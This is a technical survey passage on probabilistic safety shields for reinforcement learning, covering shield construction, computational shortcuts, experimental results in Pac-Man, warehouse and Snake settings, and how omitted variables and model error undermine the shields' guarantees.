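Heck and colleagues construct shields that stay within the limit without requiring the agent to choose budgets. The shield records the past states and the agent's past action probabilities, and changes a choice only if this history does not justify it.

Their pessimistic shield assumes that the agent behaves as dangerously as possible wherever the shield has not observed its choices. In the example with three crossings, the worst possible behaviour has a risk of 0.271. To stay within the limit of 0.2, the agent must first make choices that lower this risk by at least 0.071. Taking the first detour lowers it to 0.19, so the shield then permits the second crossing. The shield never permits the first crossing with certainty, because it doesn't assume that the agent will take a detour later.

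Heck and colleagues also build a less restrictive shield from recorded choices, which can come from an agent's log files. They start with a shield that permits only the safest actions. The program then takes one recorded choice at a time and temporarily permits it, along with the earlier choices needed to reach it. It calculates the highest risk any agent could incur under the enlarged shield and keeps the addition if that risk is within the limit.

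For the three crossings, the construction could go like this:

| Recorded choice | Highest risk if permitted | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Use the first crossing | 0.19 | Keep |
| Use the second after using the first | 0.271 | Reject |
| Use the second after taking the first detour | 0.19 | Keep |

The resulting shield permits either crossing but not both. A shield without memory would always have to forbid one of them. Heck and colleagues also develop a version without memory, because it needs less storage and can apply one recorded choice to many histories.

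With more recorded choices, the constructed shield approaches what Heck and colleagues call a saturated shield, one that cannot permit another policy without losing its safety guarantee. An environment can have many saturated shields, and the order of the recorded choices affects which one the constructed shield approaches. If the program first permits a risky choice that earns no reward, it may later have to reject a useful one.

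An online version starts without any records. It records the choices the agent proposes during an episode and extends the shield before the next one. Updating during an episode would be unsafe, even if the program checked each update. In the earlier example, two states are equally likely, each has a disastrous action, and the limit is 0.5. In either state, the program could permit the disastrous action on the assumption that the agent would behave safely in the other. Since each episode visits only one of the two states, the program would permit the disastrous action every time, and an agent that always picks it would have a risk of 1.

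These guarantees require a finite, fully known MDP, a known starting state, and access to the agent's action probabilities at each step. The budget shield leaves more freedom to a learner that can plan its risks. Heck and colleagues' shields suit an agent that already exists, though they may block some of its safe choices.

### Reducing the computation further

Removing the task dynamics often leaves a fragment that is still too large to solve, so Jansen and colleagues make several further reductions, starting with a finite horizon. This saves computation and can also make the risks more informative. If a collision is certain to happen eventually whatever the robot does, every action has a risk of 1 without a horizon, and the $\delta$ rule blocks nothing. Over ten steps, the risks may differ a lot between actions.

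A finite horizon must also be long enough for the shield to detect a danger while the robot can still avoid it. Suppose the robot can enter a one-way aisle where a collision is certain after 12 steps. At the entrance, a 10-step shield calculates a risk of zero. By the time the collision is within the shield's horizon, the robot can no longer turn back.

With a fixed horizon, the program can ignore adversaries that are too far away to reach the robot in time. If the robot and a forklift each move at most one place per step, the distance between them shrinks by at most two per step, so a forklift more than 20 moves away cannot reach the robot within ten steps. Leaving it out doesn't change the collision risk over those ten steps, provided it also cannot affect how closer forklifts move.

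The program can also calculate the risks for each state separately. The $\delta$ rule never removes the safest action, so blocking actions in one state does not change the lowest achievable risk in any other. The program builds a small MDP for each state in which the agent has to choose, containing the states reachable from it within the horizon. Jansen and colleagues replace one fragment of about $10^{12}$ states with many MDPs of about $10^6$ states each in their largest Pac-Man example. This saves memory and lets several processors work at once, but the small MDPs overlap, so the program may repeat some calculations.

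Some designers shield only the most dangerous places, as Jansen and colleagues do for crossings near the warehouse exit. The risks in the table are still calculated as if the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards, even where no shield restricts it.

The program can wait until the robot is moving before it calculates any risks. Heck and colleagues list this approach, online shielding, as a way to avoid computing risks for every state and action. It is useful when the robot makes decisions only at junctions. If the robot enters a corridor that takes four steps to cross, the program works out where the forklift could be when the robot reaches the next junction. For each possible position, it calculates the risk of each action at that junction over the chosen horizon. When the robot arrives, the shield looks up the risks for the forklift's actual position. If the forklift takes a route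 that rules out some of those positions while the robot is still in the corridor, the program can discard them and recalculate.

Averaging the risks over the possible positions would save storage but lose information. If the forklift has a 0.1 chance of being in the exit lane when the robot arrives, entering the lane has an average risk of 0.1. But by the time the robot has to decide, the forklift is either out of the lane or in it, so the risk is either 0 or 1.

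Online shielding needs enough time between decisions to finish its calculation. If the robot reaches the next decision point before the calculation is finished, it must be able to wait safely. If every location requires a decision, there may be almost no time to calculate, and the number of possible choices within the horizon grows quickly.

### Treating adversaries one at a time

A model with the robot and four forklifts in the 30-place warehouse has $30^5$, or 24.3 million, combinations of positions. Four models with one forklift each have only $4 \times 900 = 3{,}600$ in total. Jansen and colleagues use this saving. They argue that collisions with different adversaries are independent, so the program can calculate the risk from each adversary separately and combine the results by the inclusion–exclusion principle. For two adversaries, the combined risk is

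$$r = r_1 + r_2 - r_1r_2.$$

This formula is correct for a fixed route if the robot's moves always succeed and the forklifts move independently. But the shield uses the lowest risk over all routes, and the safest route past one forklift may lead straight into the other.

A constructed example, which is not from Jansen and colleagues, shows how large the error can be. A room has a one-way entrance and two exits. One forklift is parked in the left exit and another in the right. A robot that enters cannot stop or turn back, so its next move must be through one of the exits. The risk of entering depends on which forklifts the model includes:

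| Calculation | Safest exit | Risk of entering |
|---|---|---|
| Only the forklift in the left exit | Right | 0 |
| Only the forklift in the right exit | Left | 0 |
| Combined by the formula | No common choice | $0 + 0 - 0 \times 0 = 0$ |
| Both forklifts in one model | Neither is safe | 1 |

The shield therefore lets the robot enter, although a collision is then certain. It may even force the robot to enter. If driving past the room has a risk of 0.01, the $\delta$ rule blocks that option for any positive $\delta$, because entering appears to have no risk. Inside the room, the formula correctly gives both exits a risk of 1, but by then the robot cannot avoid a collision.

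In arenas like those of Jansen and colleagues, where the robot's moves always succeed, the formula can never overestimate the risk. Let $A_n^1$ and $A_n^2$ be the best chances of avoiding each forklift alone for $n$ steps, and $A_n$ the best chance of avoiding both. With no steps left, $A_0 = A_0^1A_0^2$. If $A_n \le A_n^1A_n^2$ in every state for some $n$, then

$$A_{n+1} \le \max_a\left(\mathbb{E}_a[A_n^1]\,\mathbb{E}_a[A_n^2]\right) \le \max_a \mathbb{E}_a[A_n^1]\,\max_a \mathbb{E}_a[A_n^2] = A_{n+1}^1A_{n+1}^2.$$

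Here $\mathbb{E}_a$ is the average over the forklifts' next moves after the robot's move $a$. The second inequality comes from letting the robot choose a different move for each forklift, which it cannot really do. The formula's risk, $1-A_n^1A_n^2$, is therefore at most the true risk, $1-A_n$. If the robot can slip, the formula can overestimate or underestimate the risk, because one slip may expose the robot to both forklifts at once.

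This may matter in Pac-Man, where ghosts can surround the player. Jansen and colleagues report that their shield cannot prevent this for long enough with three or four ghosts, which they attribute to the ten-step horizon. Treating the ghosts separately could also contribute, because a surrounded player can escape any one ghost but not all of them together. Their experiments do not separate these two possible causes.

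A safer approach is to put all adversaries that could reach the robot within the horizon into one model. If only two of the four forklifts are close enough, the model has $30^3 = 27{,}000$ combinations of positions. If that is still too many, the program can choose a fixed route for the robot, calculate the risk from each forklift along it, and combine those risks. The result is the exact risk of that route, so it is never below the lowest achievable risk. In the room with two exits, every route has a risk of 1, so a shield with an absolute threshold below 1 would keep the robot out as long as the robot has a safer option.

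## What experiments have measured

A shield built from a model of only the safety-relevant dynamics could take less computation than one built from the full model, prevent violations, and help the agent learn its task faster. To measure the saving in computation, researchers would have to build both shields for the same environment. To measure the effect on violations, they only need to count violations with and without the shield. Learning speed is harder to measure because a shielded agent scores better simply by avoiding penalties, even if it has learned nothing.

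The main experiments compare a shielded agent with an unshielded one. This gives good evidence about violations, but it doesn't separate the effects of learning from those of protection or measure the saving in computation.

### Pac-Man and a warehouse

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) tested the whole process, from observing adversaries in small arenas to training an agent under the finished shield, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, the conference version of their work. In their Pac-Man game, the agent earned 10 points for each dot and lost 1 point per step. It gained 500 points for clearing the maze and lost 500 if a ghost caught it, and either event ended the episode. The agent was a simple learner that observed only the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision with a ghost was imminent, and whether a ghost was one step away. It trained for 300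 episodes, either with a shield that looked ten steps ahead or with no shield.

| Maze | Ghosts | Score, no shield | Score, shield | Win rate, no shield | Win rate, shield | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −359.6 | 535.3 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 10 minutes |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −195.6 | 253.9 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 18 minutes |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −220.8 | −40.5 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 1 hour |
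| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.5 hours |

Every episode ends in a win or a capture, so the win rates also give the rate of violations. In the smallest maze, the shield cut captures from 96 to 16 per cent of episodes. In the largest, the ghosts caught Pac-Man in almost every episode, with or without the shield. The shielded agent still scored about 470 points more there because the shield postponed the capture. Excluding the 500-point penalty, it earned about 840 points per episode and the unshielded agent about 371.

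A classic Pac-Man maze has roughly $10^{12}$ states in the fragment and $10^{50}$ in the full model, so nobody has computed the full shield for comparison. The time saved by using the fragment can't be inferred from these counts, because the computation for the largest maze also relied on the short horizon, on separate calculations for each ghost, and on splitting the work into 269,426 model-checking runs. Jansen and colleagues round the time for that computation to six hours on a single thread. Measuring the saving directly would require a maze small enough to solve with both models. With ten dots, the full model would have up to 1,024 times as many states as the fragment.

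Jansen and colleagues also claim that shielded learning needs "orders of magnitude fewer episodes". In a run of 300 episodes, a factor of 100 would mean that the shielded agent performed as well after three episodes as the unshielded agent did after 300. An agent can hardly learn much in three episodes, so a gap of that size would come mostly from the shield's protection. The average scores can't separate this protection from faster learning, because they cover the whole training phase and the shield blocks dangerous moves from the first episode.

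In the warehouse experiment, the agent earns 20 points for loading a package and 20 for delivering it, and loses 1 point per step. A collision costs 500 points, delivering everything earns 500, and both end the episode. Jansen and colleagues varied how many of the crossings nearest the exit had a shield:

| Crossings shielded | Score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −186 | 0.16 |
| 2 | −27.6 | 0.31 |
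| 4 | 303 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 420 | 0.71 |

Collisions ended 84 per cent of episodes without a shield and 29 per cent with eight shielded crossings. Only the shield's coverage changed, and the results improved with every increase, which is stronger evidence than a single comparison with no shield.

Shielding more than eight crossings made little further difference, so gaps in coverage probably don't explain most of the remaining collisions. Other possible causes are the ten-step horizon, the risks that the $\delta$ rule permits, and errors in the behaviour models. The experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

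### Two-player Snake

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests online shielding, which calculates risks during play, on a game in which two snakes move through a maze of corridors. Each snake tries to be the first to eat all the apples of its own colour, and can also win by cutting the other off. The shield has to keep its snake's head from hitting the other snake or its own body. The shield's model includes the positions of both snakes' bodies but not the apples.

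The researchers timed 200 shield computations for each combination of horizon and snake length. With horizons of up to 17 steps, every computation took less than a second. With a horizon of 20, computations took less than a second on average and about three seconds at worst. The time grew exponentially with the horizon, averaging more than ten seconds near 30 steps. Snake length greatly increases the number of possible states, but it only slightly affected the computation time because the program explores only the states reachable within the horizon.

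The researchers contrast these times with the six hours that Jansen and colleagues needed for a ten-step shield. The games differ, and the six hours produced a table for every decision, while the online program handles one decision at a time. At one second per decision, 21,600 decisions would also take six hours. Online shielding has the advantage of spreading the computation over the game and skipping states that the agent never visits, but a long training run may need more computation in total.

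In the first learning experiment, a simple agent trained with a 15-step shield never lost a game to a collision during training. Afterwards it won 96 of 100 games with the shield still on, while an agent trained without a shield won 54. This is a weak test of learning because both agents observed only the distance to the next apple, so the unshielded agent could hardly learn to avoid the other snake.

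The second set of experiments used neural networks that received the map, both snakes, and the apples as input. One agent's rewards encouraged it to collect apples and another's to cut off its opponent, which requires getting dangerously close. Some shields were "informed", meaning the agent lost 100 points for every action the shield blocked, even though the agent never carried it out. Every shielded agent earned more reward during training than its unshielded counterpart.

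The researchers then tested the more reckless agent's final policies for 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without. The threshold $\lambda$ is the highest risk that the training shield permitted:

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, $\lambda=0.01$ | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, $\lambda=0.01$ | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, $\lambda=0.5$ | 741 | 925 |

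This design separates a shield's protection during testing from its effect on learning. All four policies did about equally well when tested with a shield. Win counts near 910 out of 1,000 can easily differ by up to about 25 by chance, so the results don't clearly show that training with a shield produced a better policy. When tested without a shield, the agent trained without one won by far the most games. It also had fewer collisions, as did the apple-collecting agent trained without a shield.

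A likely explanation is that a shielded agent never experiences the consequences of a blocked action. Without a penalty, the agent may still prefer that action and take it once nothing blocks it. Informed shields were meant to correct this, but helped only partly. The researchers suggest that the penalty comes too early. The shield blocks actions that could lead to a collision several steps later, so the agent learns less about which action directly causes the crash. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training. In the warehouse, a well-trained robot whose shield was removed could have more collisions than if it had trained without one.

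### A comparison with constrained learning

In the early experiments, the unshielded agent had to learn about danger from penalties. By 2025, algorithms that treat safety as a separate constraint were widely used, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2025) compared their budget shield with two of them. PPO-Lagrangian adds a penalty for violations to PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and adjusts the penalty's size during training. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) tries to keep each policy update within the safety limit. The researchers also compared their shield with ordinary PPO, which ignores safety. The shielded agents used PPO as well.

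The largest of the six environments was a Pac-Man maze of 15 by 19 cells with one ghost and a coin in every position. Each coin earned 1 point, and the probability of the ghost catching Pac-Man in an episode of up to 1,000 steps had to be at most 0.01. The shield's model included the positions and directions of Pac-Man and the ghost but not the coins, and had more than 100,000 states. Training lasted 500,000 steps. The other environments were a streaming task and four grids with bombs or lava, with between 81 and 900 states.

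The shielded agents stayed within the safety limit in every environment, during training and afterwards. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO also seemed to learn the constraint, but they earned much less reward, and neither optimised the reward in every environment. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest that these algorithms may converge slowly when the limit is very strict.

The shield had an advantage in this comparison because only it had a model of the safety dynamics, while PPO-Lagrangian and CPO had to learn about the dangers by trial and error. The results therefore show that a designer who has such a model gains a lot by using it, but not how the algorithms would compare with equal information.

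Compared with ordinary PPO, the shield made learning slightly slower in most environments and much slower in the two where the agent has to cross or go around lava. There, PPO immediately learns to go straight ahead, while the shielded agent has to find a safe detour. The 2020 Pac-Man results are consistent with this, because a capture in those experiments took away 500 points and ended the episode, so blocking captures raised the score directly. A shield that works as intended can still slow learning if the safe task is harder than the unsafe one.

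Reward is also a poor measure of safety. In Pranger and Könighofer's lava environment, the unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

### Varying the error in the shield's model

All these shields depend on a model, so it matters how quickly they get worse when the model is wrong. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt and colleagues tested the effect of errors in the probabilities by comparing shields based on estimated probabilities with an "oracle" shield, computed in the same way from the true ones. In most of their five environments, the two led to about the same number of violations during training. The researchers calculated the risk of each final policy with a model checker, which is much more precise than counting violations in a few test episodes.

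They also tracked the model's average error. For each state and action, they took half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated probabilities, then averaged the results, leaving out transitions that were certain. The first update, after 1,000 episodes, reduced the error most. Later updates changed the average little because they mainly improved the estimates for transitions on the agent's usual routes.

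The average error is therefore a poor guide to safety. Suppose a model of the example warehouse has the right probabilities everywhere except at one crossing, where it gives a collision risk of 0.10 instead of 0.19. The average error over 4,500 combinations of state and action is 0.00002, but the shield underestimates the risk at that crossing by almost half.

Updating the model can also disrupt learning. In three environments, rewards dropped temporarily after an update because the new shield permitted different actions and the agent had to adapt its policy. The first update had the largest effect because the initial shield was built without data and treated almost every action as unsafe.

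A model can also be too short-sighted. Brorholt and colleagues varied the horizon from 6 to 200 steps. In their crossroads environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding, riskier one, and then follows it for 100 steps. In the gravity environment, it collects rewards near a gravity well that may drag it in. The table gives the average reward and the share of unsafe episodes under the final policies:

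| Horizon | Crossroads, reward | Crossroads, unsafe | Gravity, reward | Gravity, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

At the crossroads, agents kept taking the risky road until the horizon covered the road's whole length. Near the gravity well, each increase in the horizon made the agent safer but lowered its reward. The oracle shield allowed a much higher reward at 100 steps, so part of that reduction comes from the cautious probability estimates. In the aircraft environment, where episodes last 20 steps, changing the horizon made almost no difference.

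Two other studies are relevant to model error. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2026) varied the error by changing the number of samples used to compute their point estimates and intervals. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, use a simulation of the environment to choose among safe actions, whereas other shields often pick one at random or switch to a fixed backup controller. They report that in grid environments the method was robust to differences between simulation and reality without further training. This is encouraging for differences in how often transitions occur, but a shield's guarantee does not cover transitions that its model treats as impossible.

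### Whether the missing variables could have mattered

These studies vary probabilities, horizons and the number of shielded crossings. None deliberately removes a variable that affects safety and measures the result. In Brorholt and colleagues' tests, the model errors are only in the transition probabilities.

The Pac-Man experiments leave out the dots and coins, which earn points but don't block, slow or speed up anyone. Leaving them out is harmless, like dropping the parcels in version A of the example warehouse, so the good results can't show what would happen in version B. The arcade original could have tested this, because Pac-Man can eat the ghosts for a short time after swallowing a power pellet. A shield for that game would block harmless moves if it didn't record whether a pellet was active.

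The evidence from the other two games is less clear. Jansen and colleagues leave the other forklifts' loads out of their warehouse model. This omission could account for some of the remaining collisions, but no run used a model that included the loads. In Snake, a trained agent controls the opponent and wins by eating its own apples, so its route presumably depends on where they are. The shield's model has no apples, so it can at best contain the average frequency of each of the opponent's turns.

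The simple Snake agent still had no collisions during training, possibly because its shield permitted only the safest corridors. If the model includes every turn the opponent could make, a corridor with zero risk is safe within the horizon however often the opponent makes each turn. Errors in the modeled frequencies then matter only when every corridor has some risk. A shield that permits some risk depends much more on those frequencies, so the Snake result doesn't show that leaving out the apples would be safe with such a shield.

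A direct test would need only a small simulator of version B. Researchers could train the same agent under two shields, one using the 900 position pairs and one that also includes the load, and count collisions separately for loaded and empty crossings. With a permitted risk of 0.15 per action, the first shield would allow loaded crossings because it estimates their risk at 0.10. The second would block them because it uses their real risk of 0.19.

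## What fails when an omitted variable affects safety

In version B of the warehouse, the load changes how long the robot spends on a crossing, so a model that tracks only positions wrongly assigns the same risk to loaded and empty robots. An omitted variable can also change how an adversary moves, or make possible a move that the model rules out. Even if the model's transitions are correct, the specification may leave out a danger or the software may misread the current state.

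The arcade game Pac-Man illustrates most of these failures. In the simplified versions that shielding researchers describe, dots or coins only earn points, but in the original game they also affect who catches whom. *The Pac-Man Dossier* (Pittman, 2015) describes the original rules, which come from the game's disassembled code or agree with it. A maze starts with 244 dots, including four large "energizers" (power pellets).

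### Dots that slow the agent down

On the first level, Pac-Man moves at 80 per cent of the top speed and the ghosts at 75 per cent, so in an empty corridor Pac-Man gains one place on a following ghost for every 16 places travelled. But Pac-Man stops for a sixtieth of a second at every dot. In a corridor full of dots, this lowers Pac-Man's average speed to about 71 per cent, and the ghost gains about one place for every 18 travelled.

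A model that leaves out the dots has to use the same speed for Pac-Man in both corridors. With the higher speed, the shield permits escape routes on which a ghost would catch him. With the lower speed, it blocks safe routes. The load in version B causes the same problem.

Designers can easily miss this failure because it concerns the agent's own movement, which they may think they fully know. In the arenas of Jansen and colleagues, every move takes exactly one turn, so the model cannot represent a slower agent.

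### A ghost that speeds up as the dots run out

All the ghosts start a level at the same speed, but the red one, Blinky, speeds up twice. On the first level, Blinky becomes at least as fast as Pac-Man when 20 dots remain, and faster when 10 remain. The ghosts also regularly stop chasing Pac-Man and retreat to their corners for a few seconds. Once 20 dots remain, Blinky keeps chasing during these breaks.

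To predict this, the fragment would need to record the number of remaining dots and whether Blinky is waiting for another ghost, Clyde, to leave the pen in the middle of the maze. After Pac-Man loses a life, Blinky goes back to normal until Clyde leaves the pen.

The dots also affect how many ghosts are in the maze. On the first level, the ghost Inky stays in the pen until Pac-Man has eaten 30 dots, and Clyde stays until he has eaten 60 more. Pac-Man can't keep them there by not eating, because a timer releases the next ghost if he goes four seconds without eating a dot.

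On early levels, an energizer makes the ghosts edible, slows them down, and makes them turn at random for a few seconds. A shield built without this effect is too cautious during those seconds. It can also be too permissive the rest of the time if the designer estimates the ghosts' habits by counting their moves, because the counts mix the frightened ghosts' random moves with the normal ghosts' pursuit and make normal ghosts look less dangerous than they are.

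### Moves that the model does not contain

Ghosts reverse direction only when the game forces them to, which happens when they switch between chasing and retreating and when Pac-Man eats an energizer. After the fourth retreat on a level, the switching stops and only energizers can reverse them.

Suppose a designer models this last phase with positions and directions but no energizers. Ghosts never reverse in this model, so following closely behind one looks completely safe. But if Pac-Man eats an energizer while following a ghost, the ghost turns around. From level 19 onwards, ghosts still reverse but no longer become edible, so Pac-Man can run straight into a dangerous one.

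In a warehouse, a full rack blocks the forklift, but an empty one might leave a gap that it can drive through. A model based on the original floor plan would give this move a probability of zero, even though the robot makes it possible by removing parcels as part of its job.

### Dangers that the specification leaves out

The arcade game detects a collision when Pac-Man and a ghost occupy the same square. If they swap squares in the same sixtieth of a second, they never share a square, so Pac-Man passes through the ghost unharmed.

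The specification for the example warehouse has the same gap. If the robot and the forklift move in the same step, they can swap places, which in a real aisle means a head-on collision. The specification doesn't count this as a violation, so the shield permits it. The models of Jansen and colleagues avoid the problem because the agents take turns, so the robot would have to enter the forklift's place before the forklift could leave. The Pac-Man rule of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also requires two locations to differ, which rules out swaps only if the characters do not move simultaneously.

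A specification can also omit a type of danger. Suppose some parcels contain acid and the robot may drop them on a ramp. If the specification covers only collisions, a fragment that leaves out the parcels' contents can still satisfy the quotient condition. The theorem about shields on quotients then correctly bounds the probability of a collision, but not of a spill. Tracing dependencies back from the specification would not reveal the problem either.

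### Wrong readings of the state

A shield with a correct table still fails if the software looks up the wrong entry. Suppose parcels do not affect how anything moves, as in version A, but full shelves block the robot's camera. When the camera cannot see the forklift, the software looks up the entry for the forklift's last recorded position, which may be wrong if the forklift has since moved.

The table gives a crossing risk of 0.01 when the forklift is far away and 0.10 when it is near, and the shield permits risks up to 0.05. Behind full shelves, suppose the forklift is actually near in 20 per cent of the cases in which the software records it as far away. The real risk of a crossing that the shield permits there is

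$$0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.028,$$

almost three times the risk in the table. The model satisfies the quotient condition, but the safety theorem also requires the shield to receive the correct fragment state at every step. The shelves are irrelevant to movement and still relevant to safety, because they affect what the camera can see.

### What the games in shielding research contain

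Jansen and colleagues built their Pac-Man game on an existing teaching program from Berkeley. They describe dots and ghosts, but do not mention changes of speed or specify whether any of their mazes included energizers. In their shield's model, the dots do not affect the ghosts' behaviour.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues fully specify how the ghost moves, and its movement doesn't depend on the coins. In the slippery version of their game, Pac-Man's chosen move succeeds with probability 0.9 wherever the coins are. Leaving the coins out of the safety model is therefore correct for their game, but a designer who reused that model for the original arcade game would get the wrong risks.

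### The risk of an average crossing

In version B, the collision risk is 0.10 when the robot crosses empty and 0.19 when loaded. Suppose the crossing lies between the shelves and the delivery point, and that the robot can return to the shelves along an aisle the forklift never uses.

Before training, the operators record 1,000 crossings by a robot that mostly wanders around. It is empty for 800 of them and loaded for 200, so on average they record 80 collisions with an empty robot and 38 with a loaded one. A fragment that contains only positions combines the two groups into a single risk:

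$$0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.19 = 0.118.$$

A shield that permits risks up to 0.15 therefore permits every crossing. If the fragment included the load, the shield would permit empty crossings and block loaded ones.

The operators then train an agent that earns a reward for each delivery and a small penalty for each step. Crossing without a parcel earns no reward, so the agent soon crosses loaded almost every time. If 95 per cent of its crossings are loaded, the actual collision risk per crossing is $0.05 \times 0.10 + 0.95 \times 0.19 \approx 0.186$. The model predicts 118 collisions in 1,000 crossings, but the robot has about 186.

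A penalty for collisions could eventually change this behaviour. With the 500-point penalty from the warehouse game of Jansen and colleagues, an agent would lose an average of 95 points per loaded crossing, far more than the 20 points it earns for a delivery. An agent that observes its load could therefore learn to avoid crossing while loaded, but it would have to learn this from the collisions that the shield was supposed to prevent.

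The combined estimate can also make the shield too strict. If the limit were 0.11, the shield would block every crossing, including the empty ones, whose real risk is 0.10.

### Why the probabilities depend on the policy

The figure of 0.118 depends on the robot that collected the data as well as on the warehouse. Let $x$ be the fragment's state, $y$ the omitted variables and $\pi$ the policy that produced the data. The transition frequencies in the data then approach

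$$P^{\pi}(x' \mid x,a) = \sum_y d^{\pi}(y \mid x,a)\,P(x' \mid x,y,a),$$

where $d^{\pi}(y \mid x,a)$ is the share of occasions on which the omitted variables had the value $y$ when the agent took action $a$ in state $x$. In the warehouse, these shares are 0.8 for empty and 0.2 for loaded.

If the quotient condition holds, the last factor is the same for every $y$, and since the shares add up to 1, the policy drops out of the formula. If the condition fails, the probabilities for the same fragment generally depend on the policy. More data from the wandering robot would only bring the estimate closer to 0.118, because the mix of crossings would stay the same.

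Even in a simulator, the estimated risk depends on the share of samples in which the robot is loaded, and the designer has to choose that share. If the designer loads the robot in half of the samples, the estimated risk is 0.145, which is still below the limit of 0.15.

Training is likely to greatly change how often each value of an omitted variable occurs, because these variables usually describe the task and the agent earns its reward by changing them. In arcade Pac-Man, the ghost Blinky speeds up when only 20 dots remain. Beginners usually lose before then, so data from their games would contain few examples of a fast Blinky. A shield based on those data may keep the agent alive longer early in the level, so it reaches the final part, where the model is wrong, more often. In Jansen and colleagues' experiments, shielded agents cleared the smallest maze far more often than unshielded ones.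 The ghosts there apparently did not change near the end, but if they had, the unshielded games would have provided little data about the change.

Updating the model during training would correct it slowly, and only after many collisions. Suppose the software adds the trained agent's crossings to the original 1,000 and recalculates the average. The estimate exceeds 0.15 only after about 900 more crossings, about 167 of which end in collisions. The shield then blocks the crossing for empty robots as well as loaded ones.

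### Narrow intervals around the wrong number

A cautious designer might use the upper end of a confidence interval instead of the estimate itself. The following table uses 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson intervals and assumes that the number of collisions is close to its average:

| Recorded crossings | Collisions | Interval | Contains 0.10 | Contains 0.19 | Decision with a limit of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
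| 100 | 12 | 0.064 to 0.200 | Yes | Yes | Block every crossing |
| 1,000 | 118 | 0.099 to 0.140 | Yes | No | Permit every crossing |
| 20,000 | 2,360 | 0.114 to 0.123 | No | No | Permit every crossing |

With 100 recorded crossings, the interval is wide enough to include the real risk for a loaded robot, so the shield blocks the crossing. With 1,000, the whole interval is below the limit, so the shield permits the crossing, and the extra data has made it less safe. With 20,000, the interval contains neither of the two real risks.

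The calculation is correct, but the interval allows only for sampling error in the average risk for a robot that is loaded on 20 per cent of its crossings, not for a change in how often the robot is loaded. A much higher confidence level would not help. The 900-state fragment needs a $\tau$ of about $1.2 \times 10^{-8}$ for 95 per cent confidence in all its intervals together. With that $\tau$, 20,000 crossings give an interval of roughly 0.105 to 0.131.

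The confidence guarantee of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues does not apply here, because the positions in version B have no single true probability for the intervals to contain. The designer could not detect this from the recorded positions, and could easily mistake a narrow interval for evidence that the model is good.

### How errors add up over time

If the model is only slightly wrong at each step, the error in the risks computed from it is limited. The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Let $\eta$ be the largest total-variation distance, over all full states and actions, between the real distribution over next fragment states and the model's. For a loaded crossing the distance is $0.19 - 0.118 = 0.072$, and for an empty one it is $0.118 - 0.10 = 0.018$. If the model is exact everywhere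 else, $\eta$ is 0.072.

We can see how the errors add up by comparing two copies of the warehouse that start in the same state and use the same policy. Positions change as they really do in one copy and according to the model in the other. Both copies include the load and the shelves, since the policy may depend on them.

As long as the copies are in the same state, the agent can make the same random choice of action in both. It is then possible to draw their next positions together so that they differ with probability at most $\eta$. If the positions agree, the copies can also share the same next load and shelf contents. The probability that the copies separate at any point in the first $T$ steps is therefore at most $T\eta$. If they never separate, either both have a collision or neither does. It follows that

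$$\left|\Pr_{\text{real}}(\text{violation within } T \text{ steps}) - \Pr_{\text{model}}(\text{violation within } T \text{ steps})\right| \le T\eta.$$

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use this argument, known as a coupling, in one of their proofs. Their abstraction is exact, so their $\eta$ measures only the error in the learned probabilities. The argument also works with an omitted variable, provided $\eta$ bounds the error for the worst of the merged states. If a shield limits the violation probability to $p$ in the model, the real violation probability over $T$ steps is then at most $p + T\eta$.

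With $\eta = 0.01$, the risk can change by at most 0.1 over 10 steps. The last column below shows how large the difference can actually get, using a case in which the model contains no danger and the real environment has a 0.01 chance of a violation at every step:

| Steps | Limit $T\eta$ | Real risk when the model's risk is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.096 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.395 |
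| 100 | 1.00 | 0.634 |
| 500 | 5.00 | 0.993 |

The limit gives no information from 100 steps onwards, because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. The 2025 Pac-Man experiment described earlier had episodes of up to 1,000 steps and allowed a capture probability of 0.01. There, $\eta$ would have to be at most 0.00001 to guarantee that model error adds no more than another 0.01. Each risk computed by a shield with a ten-step horizon is within $10\eta$ of the real ten-step risk, but errors continue to add up over the rest of the run.

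The limit is more useful if the model is wrong in only a few places. The difference in risk is at most the average number of visits to those places multiplied by the error at each visit. For a robot that makes two loaded crossings per shift and no empty ones, the difference is at most $2 \times 0.072 = 0.144$, however many steps the shift lasts. The model risk is 0.222 and the real risk is 0.344, so the actual difference is about 0.12. But the number of loaded crossings depends on the policy, so training can increase this limit too.

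### One missing transition in a worst-case model

A worst-case shield does not use how often each outcome occurs, so the proportion of loaded to empty crossings in the data cannot bias it. If its model allows a crossing to take either one or two steps, the shield allows only actions that are safe in both cases. Its guarantee fails if the model leaves out either duration.

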